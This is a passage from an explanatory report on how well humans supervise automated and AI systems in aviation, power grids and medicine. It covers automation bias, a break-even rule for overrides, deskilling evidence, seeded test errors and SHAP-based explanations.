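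On Lion Air flight 610, a sensor read about 20 degrees too high and the stick shaker started at takeoff. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered the movement, and MCAS activated again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes, until the crew no longer fully corrected the movements and lost control. KNKT thinks the noise of the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the turning trim wheel, one of the cues Boeing expected pilots to notice.

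A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. The captain had talked with an engineer about replacing the sensor before departure. After several nose-down movements, he used the cutout switches, then turned the system back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. He also asked off-duty crew on board to help. But the maintenance log was incomplete, and the next crew may not have known about the stick shaker or the nose-down movements. Neither crew knew about MCAS, because Boeing had not told pilots about it.

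After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instructed pilots to use the cutout switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed those switches and, according to the flight data, apparently used them. But the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS soon made another nose-down movement, and the aircraft dived. Recovery required much more than diagnosing the problem correctly and using the switches.

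The optimistic time budget also weakened the design's other safeguards. Because Boeing expected pilots to cope, it rated an unwanted MCAS movement as "major" instead of "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The lower rating allowed Boeing to leave out a second sensor input and did not require the detailed failure analysis that, in KNKT's view, could have exposed the dependence on a single sensor.

KNKT also found problems with maintenance and crew training, so response time was not the only cause. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with the rules. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) treats this as evidence that the rules themselves were flawed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that may accompany a failure when they estimate how pilots will respond. It also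 wanted aircraft systems to show pilots more clearly which action to take first. The same approach would suit control rooms, where operators should practise responding to a fault together with the alarms it would set off.

### Assistants that ask for help early

An AI assistant could also give operators more time to respond by warning them when it has low confidence in its own next actions, before anything has failed. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, argue that operators cannot keep supervising everything on dozens of screens as grids become more complex. Such warnings would let them concentrate on the situations where they are needed.

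Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, tested this idea in a competition. Software agents ran part of a simulated power grid for 24 separate weeks, while an opponent disconnected a line about once a day. An agent could send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. The organisers considered 35 minutes before a failure the ideal time for an alarm. They gave no credit for alarms less than 10 minutes ahead, which would leave no time for a proper study, or more than an hour ahead, which would be too unspecific. If the grid failed, a valid alarm scored:

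100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| / 25) × area factor

The area factor was 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. An alarm 20 minutes before a failure therefore scored 40 points if it gave the right area and 27 if it did not. A failure without a valid alarm subtracted 200 points, and a week without a failure added 100.

To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an "attention budget", which treated the operator's attention as something the software could use up. Each alarm used one unit, the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, and an agent could save up at most three.

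The best agent kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks and gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures. Most of the missed warnings came when a strong attack caused a failure too quickly for the agent to warn of it. The agent sent one alarm every 38 hours on average, which is a light load for an operator. That comes to roughly 80 alarms, so most were not followed soon by a failure, though the agent may have solved some of the problems itself.

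In a further experiment, Marot and colleagues found that a more capable agent can be harder to supervise. They attached a simple alarm, based on overloaded and disconnected lines, to two agents. The alarm gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 monthly scenarios with an agent that never took any action, but in only 10 with an expert agent that tried to fix problems. An improved alarm that also simulated possible line failures raised the figures to 21 and 13. An agent that solves the easy problems avoids the obvious failures, and those that remain tend to be too complicated for a simple alarm to foresee.

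The competition showed that software can sometimes warn of its own failure in time. No human operators took part, so it did not test whether a person who receives the warning can understand the grid and take over within 35 minutes. Marot and colleagues concluded that the winning agents were not yet trustworthy enough. The assistant can also be confident and wrong, as it would be on the day of the stale feed.

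### Does the word "loop" hide who has control?

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that "human in the loop" often makes a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. It compares this with greenwashing, the use of flattering environmental claims to sell a product. The phrase comes from engineering, where sensors in a control loop send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to a machine. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping that person informed. Someone who receives every alarm but cannot change anything is in an information loop but not in the control loop.

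They add that many decision systems have no loop. A hospital's risk score, for example, may combine data from many sources without sending instructions back to them.

This criticism is weaker for power grids and industrial plants, where measurements and commands do form a physical loop. The terms are also useful if they specify what happens when the person does nothing. But even a precise definition leaves out a lot, such as how much time the person has. A planner with nine days to spare and an operator with 45 seconds could both be "in the loop" if the system needs their approval. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what the person can see, when they can intervene, and whether there is evidence that their intervention has any effect. An organization that cannot answer these questions should not count the person as a safeguard. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong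 automated outputs or miss problems the automation does not flag, give good reason to ask for that evidence.

### Blame without power

M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Gaube and colleagues cite Elish when they warn that supervisors can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. A company might keep a supervisor mainly to take the blame, since naming a responsible person is cheaper than giving that person the time and power to prevent harm.

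Sterz and colleagues reply with the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On their account, people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, enough knowledge and self-control. A supervisor who lacks any of these is therefore neither effective nor to blame. Changes that make supervision effective would also make it fair to hold the supervisor responsible. Responsibility can be shared, so having a capable supervisor does not excuse the company that deployed a bad system.

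People who supervise AI seem to feel some of this difference. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less causal connection to the crash than those with one. But this finding is about how supervisors see themselves, and a manager, court or journalist may judge them differently. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a legal one.

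The philosophical reply therefore explains who deserves blame but does not predict who will get it. Operators can reduce this gap by writing down, for each type of failure, how much time the supervisor will have, what information will be on the screen and which powers that person holds. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, gives some operators a legal reason to do so. If the supervisor would have too little time to respond to a failure, operators should record, before any accident, that whoever designed or approved the arrangement is responsible for that failure.

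## How well supervisors catch wrong predictions

A supervisor with enough time, information and authority can still accept a wrong prediction or overrule a correct one. Both mistakes reduce the value of supervision, and overruling correct predictions matters more as models improve.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a model is wrong at rate e. Its supervisor corrects a share c of the wrong outputs and mistakenly overrides a share f of the correct ones. The error rate that remains is:

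remaining error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors the supervisor misses, and the second is the errors the supervisor adds. With e = 2%, c = 50% and f = 1%, the system's error rate is 1% + 0.98% = 1.98%. The supervisor catches half of the model's errors and wrongly overrides only 1% of its correct predictions, yet the system is hardly more accurate than the model alone.

Supervision reduces the error rate only if:

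c / f > (1 − e) / e

For a model that errs 2% of the time, the right-hand side is 49, so the supervisor must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. The table shows the same supervisor's effect on three models.

| Model's error rate | Remaining error with c = 50% and f = 1% | Ratio c/f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 4 |
| 2% | 1.98% | 49 |
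| 0.2% | 1.10% | 499 |

With the most accurate model, the supervisor makes the error rate more than five times as high. Supervision that helped with a model's first version can therefore do harm after an upgrade, unless the supervisor learns to intervene less.

Reducing the share of correct outputs that a supervisor overrides (f) can help more than increasing the share of errors they catch (c). A supervisor who catches only 20% of errors but overrides 0.05% of correct outputs lowers a 2% error rate to 1.65%. A supervisor who overrides 1% of correct outputs would have to catch two-thirds of errors to do as well.

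The rule treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a mistaken override, supervision is worthwhile when k × c/f exceeds (1 − e)/e. On the invented grid, a missed low forecast usually does more harm than unneeded reserve. If k is 10, the c/f needed for the 2% model falls from 49 to 4.9, and the supervisor in the first example is well worth having.

Overriding a correct output can also be the more harmful mistake. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

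In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove that any fixed rule for combining two judges' predictions will sometimes be less accurate than the weaker judge alone, unless the rule nearly always follows the same judge. The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions in which both judges give calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they rate at 60% happen 60% of the time.

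Suppose a person and a model each estimate the chance of a fault as 60% or 40%, and the plant raises an alarm if either estimate is 60%.

| Ratings | Share of cases | Cases with a real fault | Response | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 60% | 25% | 100% | Alarm | 100% |
| One 60%, one 40% | 50% | 20% | Alarm | 20% |
| Both 40% | 25% | 60% | No alarm | 40% |

Both judges are calibrated and would each be right 60% of the time alone, but under this rule they are right only 45% of the time together. The theorem does not show how often such situations arise in practice. Peng and colleagues identify one form of collaboration that has guarantees, in which one judge corrects only the other's "obvious" errors. This fits the break-even rule, because a supervisor who intervenes only in obvious cases has a very low f.

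### Why people miss rare errors

Automation bias can lead people to make commission errors, where they follow a wrong output, and omission errors, where they miss a problem that the automation did not flag. In August 2003, a FirstEnergy operator made an omission error when he dismissed a phone call from a neighbouring utility because his own screen showed no fault.

Supervisors who don't trust a model too much can still miss its errors because their attention fades. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Monitoring an accurate model is a similar task, but the errors are even rarer. A daily forecast with a 2% error rate is wrong about seven times a year, and a forecaster who works one day in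 three will be on duty for two or three of those errors.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators then have to take over in unusual conditions after losing the practice that routine work used to provide. They are also supposed to check a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than a person can.

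A model's accuracy can make its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that is right, supervisors tend to catch a smaller share of wrong predictions (c) as the model's error rate (e) falls, while the ratio needed to break even rises.

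### What happens when people and models decide together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) assembled the largest collection of evidence in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They searched 5,126 papers for experiments that tested a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together, and found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons. They combined the comparisons using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

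| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The last row matters most for supervision, because companies tend to automate tasks that a model does better than their staff. Models have improved greatly since mid-2023, so more tasks probably belong in that row now.

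Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment that gave the same kind of people the same interface for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55%, and the two together 69%. The AI was also right 73% of the time at identifying birds, but people managed 81% and the combination 90%. The break-even rule implies that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the birds, because the error rate fell from 27% to 10%, and that they overruled at least 5% of its correct answers on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

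Results varied widely around these averages, and most of that variation remains unexplained. Many participants were students or online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This resembles advisory use, but the experiments could not reproduce months of monitoring a system that almost never makes errors. An average effect on accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a person would catch a rare, disastrous mistake.

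In medical trials, how well supervisors do depends heavily on the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, an older language model, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians could have gained a lot by accepting its answers more often.

Results were better in breast screening. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial shows that AI improved screening, but it had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

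### Following wrong advice

Researchers need to know what a person would have decided without the advice to measure automation bias directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology staff, including 25 pathologists and two trainee pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, they had only ten seconds.

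An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of genetic test needs. Of the 560 assessments with AI, 38 changed from right to wrong in line with a wrong AI estimate, and 29 changed from wrong to right in line with a correct one. The AI therefore led to nine more harmful changes than helpful ones, even though it reduced the average error, which fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure. Decisions can get worse in the same way whenever a risk score triggers an action at a threshold, even if the average error falls.

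There were 19 harmful changes both with and without the ten-second limit, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Participants also gave the AI more weight when rushed, while those with more experience tended to rely on it less.

Some of the 38 changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day might well estimate 23% two weeks later, and no group reassessed the images without AI to show how often this happens. The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the share of wrong AI estimates that misled a participant must have been higher. Because the AI made substantial errors on about half the images, the experiment does not show how pathologists would treat a model that is almost always right.

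Kahn and colleagues tested whether future army officers would resist wrong advice better than civilians. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile. The comparison group was 702 people from a 2022 survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Everyone had seven or ten seconds to give a first answer. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

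In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These figures include trials in which the AI was right, so its advice could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, attitudes to AI and accuracy in practice rounds.

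That adjustment matters because cadets were right in 77% of practice trials and the public in only 52%, and people who are close to guessing have good reason to take advice. The comparison still cannot isolate the effect of military training, since the groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the surveys took place three years apart. It also could not detect omission errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation.

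Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. The true rate is probably a good deal lower, because they counted everyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice, and this seems to include people whose first answer already matched it. They report 1,592 trials for the public, close to the 1,580 or so expected if those people were not excluded (702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 45% of those rounds).

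### Faster work in a simulated control room

An experiment closer to industrial work found clearer benefits. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues had 47 people operate a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. Everyone had on-screen procedures, and about half also had an AI panel that gave each fault's likely cause, sometimes before the alarm sounded, and suggested exact control settings.

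The group with AI reacted faster, brought the plant back under control sooner, followed the procedures more accurately, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. Abbas and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with similar results, in which 32 graduate students who used a decision aid for nuclear plant procedures made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster.

The other results were less favourable. The two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant in the end. When alarms came too fast to handle one by one, participants with AI struggled to recover the plant and to follow the AI's recommendations precisely. The AI group scored lower on both questionnaires about situational awareness, which is knowing what the plant is doing and what is likely to happen next, although the paper's summary reports that the group's awareness was better. The AI group also scored lower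 on overall performance, but this is hard to interpret because the paper defines the measure in two ways.

Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as the best possible response and measured human error by departures from them, so their experiment cannot show whether an operator would catch a bad suggestion. Participants with AI looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures and opened fewer diagrams of the plant. This saves time when the advice is right, but it is some cause for concern because operators have less independent information for spotting wrong advice.

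### Loss of skill

Short experiments cannot show how people change as they get used to a tool. Participants in the three experiments above saw 20 images, ten aircraft and three plant faults respectively. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of decision aids, of which only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use. It defines four effects, which an invented group of inspectors can illustrate.

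| Inspectors' experience of the tool | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| First day with it | 85% |
| Still using it after a year | 80% |
| Lost it after a year of use | 60% |

The immediate effect of the tool is a gain of 15 percentage points. The habituation effect is a loss of 5 points, perhaps because the inspectors check less carefully. The global effect is the sum of the two, a gain of 10 points. The skilling effect compares inspectors who have just lost the tool with those who never had it, and is a loss of 10 points. A one-day trial would measure only the immediate effect. The skilling effect matters especially in critical systems because a manual fallback depends on what staff can do without the tool.

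The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the video. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors working without AI at several Polish centres found precancerous growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

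This before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall, because the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* cautioned against blaming AI alone. The journal later printed several letters about the study. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as viewing the whole bowel wall, as people do when a calculator takes over arithmetic. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills staff need when the AI is missing or wrong.

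Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. They added that a loss of skill could distort other research. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients when they use AI and in 28% when they don't, a gain of 2 percentage points. If exposure to AI has reduced the unaided rate to 22%, a trial that uses these doctors as its comparison group will report a gain of 8 points, 6 of which come from the doctors' loss of skill.

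A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill among 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

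| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their later rate was 36.3%, but most of the increase from their starting rate disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors. The three with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average rate. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, and the first and last phases were an average of 17 months apart, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill.

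The trial does not rule out a substantial loss among the experienced doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the change in their odds of finding a polyp runs from a fall of 24% to a rise of 12%. The Polish result corresponds to a fall of about 27%, just outside the Norwegian interval. The two studies also measured different things, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it for some of their patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone.

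Learning endoscopy with AI from the start may not do lasting harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who trained with AI went on to have better quality measures than those who trained without it. With so few doctors, individual talent could explain the difference.

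Together these studies make loss of skill a reasonable concern, but they do not establish the effect or its size. They also apply imperfectly to control rooms, because a doctor who loses AI support still performs colonoscopies every day, while a grid operator may go years without having to run a major procedure by hand.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who sees the model's answer first no longer has a fully independent opinion. In the pathology experiment, participants gave a weight of about 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's when making their final estimates. A forecaster on the invented grid who gave roughly these weights to a personal estimate of 40,000 MW and the stale forecast of 38,000 MW would predict about 39,100 MW. With the usual 1,500 MW of reserve, the chance of a shortfall would be about 16%, compared with 80% if the forecaster accepted the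 stale forecast and 0.6% normally.

If the forecaster wrote down an estimate first, they would at least see the disagreement and could investigate a gap of 2,000 MW instead of splitting the difference. Budzyń and his co-authors mention "cognitive forcing", which covers methods that make people think before they accept an answer, as a possible way to restore critical thinking.

The experiments offer only indirect support for having supervisors give their own answer before they see the prediction. All of Kahn and colleagues' participants answered first, and wrong advice still changed some of their minds. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the benefit of answering first remains unknown. The method also takes time, so it would suit a daily forecast or a warning about a worn bearing, but not a warning that a tank will overheat in four minutes.

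### Seeded test errors

An operator needs to know c and f to apply the break-even rule. The operator can estimate f by checking how many of the outputs rejected in past overrides were right. Measuring c is harder because real errors are rare. If c is near 50%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points requires about 96 wrong outputs, which would take more than 13 years to collect at seven errors a year.

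Seeding tests staff by mixing deliberate errors into their normal work and counting how many they catch. Airport security services do this with X-ray scanners that insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags. Seeding also gives staff something to find, which should help them stay alert.

Control rooms need extra care when planting false forecasts as tests, because someone could start or stop a power plant in response. The software must reveal each test before anyone acts on it and must never send one to a closed-loop system. Staff may also start to dismiss real faults as tests. Replaying old data in a simulator avoids both problems, but people tend to pay more attention when they know they are being tested, so the measured catch rate, c, will probably be too high. Frequent tests also inflate c, because people look harder for errors when they often find them.

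### Drills and training

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in a simulator. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. Measuring only performance with AI could hide a decline in unaided skill for years.

Practising without AI on real cases can put people at risk. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per hundred with AI than before. If the whole difference was due to the AI, switching it off for 100 examinations would mean missing polyps in about eight patients. For a task like this, simulation is fairer to patients, at least when trainees are practising. A grid operator can practise at lower risk by preparing a manual forecast alongside the automatic one and comparing both with actual demand. None of these studies tested how often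 people need to practise.

General training in AI does not seem to be enough. Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. All the physicians were trained, so the trial does not show whether training reduced their mistakes. The West Point result is more encouraging, but the cadets had much more than a course on AI, including military training, a strong reason to take the task seriously and better accuracy at the task itself. Practice with the specific faults a model is likely to have, such as a frozen temperature feed, seems a better use of time than general warnings about overreliance.

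### Rotation and a narrower job

Rotating staff can limit the decline in vigilance. Mackworth's results suggest that monitoring periods of about half an hour would be ideal when almost nothing happens, though few control rooms have enough staff for that. Staff can also lose information at each handover, as happened with Lion Air's incomplete maintenance log and MISO's switched-off state estimator. A written handover that lists every disabled check and unresolved doubt would make rotation safer.

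Alternating between automated and manual work may not be enough to preserve skill. Doctors in the Polish study already performed some examinations with AI and some without, and their unaided performance still appeared to fall. Manual work may need feedback or deliberate practice to keep people skilled.

Another option is to give the supervisor a narrower job. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing a task in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it does clearly better. Only three of their 106 experiments tried this. The average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rule out a loss. On the invented grid, the forecaster could leave ordinary days to the model and check only for problems a person can confidently recognise, such as a temperature that does not match the weather outside, a public holiday missing from the calendar or a large factory that has closed for repairs.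 The forecaster would miss many errors but would rarely override the model by mistake. The forecaster can do this only if the screen shows which temperature, calendar and factory demand the model has used.

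## Explainability and whether reasons help people judge a prediction

A screen that shows which temperature the model used gives the forecaster a simple explanation. Researchers and vendors also use "explainability" for three more ambitious things. A local explanation accounts for a single output, usually by listing how much each input raised or lowered it. A readable, or interpretable, model is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Transparency about how engineers built a system covers its training data, tests, versions and known limits.

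These help different people. On the day of the stale temperature feed, a local explanation would show the forecaster how the temperature reading affected the forecast. With a readable model, the forecaster could work that out by hand. The build records would be little use then, but they could show an engineer that the training data contained no day hotter than 38 °C. A vendor can also supply one without the others, for instance by thoroughly documenting a neural network whose calculations nobody can follow.

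### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

A common form of local explanation comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's inputs as the team and its prediction as the winnings, and called the resulting method SHAP. For a model with n inputs, the contribution of input i is:

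φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a group of inputs that excludes i, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and the sum covers every such group. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. If the inputs are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the change in the expected prediction when input i is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

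The order matters because inputs can reinforce each other. Suppose heat raises demand more on weekdays, when offices run their air conditioning. Knowing only that tomorrow is hot raises a forecast by 1,000 MW, knowing only that it is a weekday raises it by 400 MW, and knowing both raises it by 2,000 MW.

| Order | Temperature adds | Weekday adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
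| Weekday first | 1,600 MW | 400 MW |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1,300 MW | 700 MW |

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up one contribution per input, only this formula has three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. Calculating the values exactly is slow when there are many inputs, because the number of groups doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample.

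For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula becomes very simple:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight the model gives to input i. The table applies this to a linear version of the invented grid's forecast. The baseline of 38,000 MW is the average forecast for a summer day. The average peak temperature is 27.5 °C, five days in seven are weekdays, and half the summer days fall in the school holidays.

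| Input | Weight | Working feed (35 °C) | Stale feed (25 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 38,000 MW | 38,000 MW |
| Temperature | 200 MW per °C | +1,500 MW | −500 MW |
| Weekday | 2,450 MW | +700 MW | +700 MW |
| School holidays | −400 MW | −200 MW | −200 MW |
| Forecast | | 40,000 MW | 38,000 MW |

Every figure in the last column correctly describes what the model did. The model received a reading of 25 °C, slightly cooler than average, and lowered the forecast by 500 MW. However, the explanation does not show whether that reading is right.

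The explanation could still help a forecaster who knows it is hot outside. Hunsicker (2026) describes how an explanation might expose a wrong output by clashing with what the user expects, as a negative contribution from temperature would during a heatwave. But the clue is easy to overlook. The temperature contribution is 2,000 MW too low, yet it appears on the screen as −500 MW, a smaller effect than the weekday's. Software that ranks inputs by the size of their contribution would put the weekday at the top. A line that reads "temperature used: 25 °C" would give the same clue more directly.

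### True to the model or true to the data

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate the average prediction when some inputs are unknown. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two methods. The "interventional" method fills in the unknown inputs as if they were unrelated to the known ones. The "observational" method uses the correlations between them, so high morning demand suggests a hot day.

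The two can give very different explanations of the same forecast. Suppose the explanation also covers morning demand, which the linear model does not use but which has a 0.9 correlation with temperature. One standard deviation of temperature is 5 °C, which changes the forecast by 1,000 MW. On the day in question, morning demand is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the other inputs are unrelated to temperature and morning demand.

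| Method | Feed | Temperature | Morning demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Working | +1,500 MW | 0 |
| Interventional | Stale | −500 MW | 0 |
| Observational | Working | +825 MW | +675 MW |
| Observational | Stale | −1,175 MW | +675 MW |

The observational method makes the fault easier to see, because it shows two inputs that normally push the forecast the same way pushing it in opposite directions. But it gives 675 MW of credit to the morning demand figure, which the model ignores, so an engineer who changed that figure would see no change in the forecast.

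Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real health data, where body mass index received credit in a model that did not use it. They argue that the right method depends on the purpose. In a test on loan applications, they set each applicant's inputs to the average in order of importance. Following the interventional ranking cut the predicted risk of default much faster, because it listed only inputs that the model used. In a test on simulated drug responses, the observational ranking found more of the genes that affected the response. For an operator who wants to know why a model gave a forecast, the interventional method is the better default. For the stale feed, the Mahalanobis distance described earlier is a better tool, because it detects the same conflict between temperature and morning demand without attributing anything to the model.

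### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves for a particular input. Faithfulness is hard to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

An invented alarm for a worn bearing makes two of these measures easy to compare. The model reads two vibration sensors, which duplicate each other, and one temperature sensor. It estimates a 90% chance of a fault from all three readings, 60% from one or both vibration readings without the temperature, and 30% from the temperature alone. One explanation for the alarm names the first vibration sensor, and the other names the temperature sensor.

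| Measure | First vibration sensor | Temperature sensor | More faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: fall in the score if the model keeps only the named input (smaller is better) | 30 points | 60 points | Vibration |
| Comprehensiveness: fall in the score if the model loses the named input (larger is better) | 0 points | 30 points | Temperature |

Removing the first vibration sensor changes nothing, because its duplicate still supplies the reading. The third measure, infidelity, changes the inputs slightly and compares the resulting change in the model's score with the change that the contributions predict.

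Shanklin and colleagues think each measure tests a different claim about the model, so no single measure has to be the true one, and users have to justify their choice by what they need the explanation for. A planner who wants to know whether one broken sensor could have caused the alarm should use comprehensiveness, but sufficiency is better for asking whether one reading is strong evidence by itself.

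Some measures of explanation quality also fail simple tests. An operator learns very little about SHAP by checking that the contributions add up to the prediction, because methods built to have this property pass automatically, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. The explanation of the stale forecast also passes this check. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) deliberately damaged explanations to test which measures would detect the damage. The infidelity measure failed to detect scrambled explanations, and two measures that reward short, concentrated explanations gave the damaged versions better scores than the intact ones.

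Selbæk and Hammer test an explanation method by rebuilding the model's predictions from the explanation alone and comparing the two on new data. Across 13 real and 9 artificial datasets, SHAP did best on real data with related inputs, while simple curves of the average prediction did slightly better when the inputs were independent. Inputs on a power grid are strongly related, which favours SHAP. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their test measures how much information a formula can extract from an explanation, not whether a person would understand it.

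### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on one prediction and get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. They rarely compared the exact numbers, since different methods use different scales.

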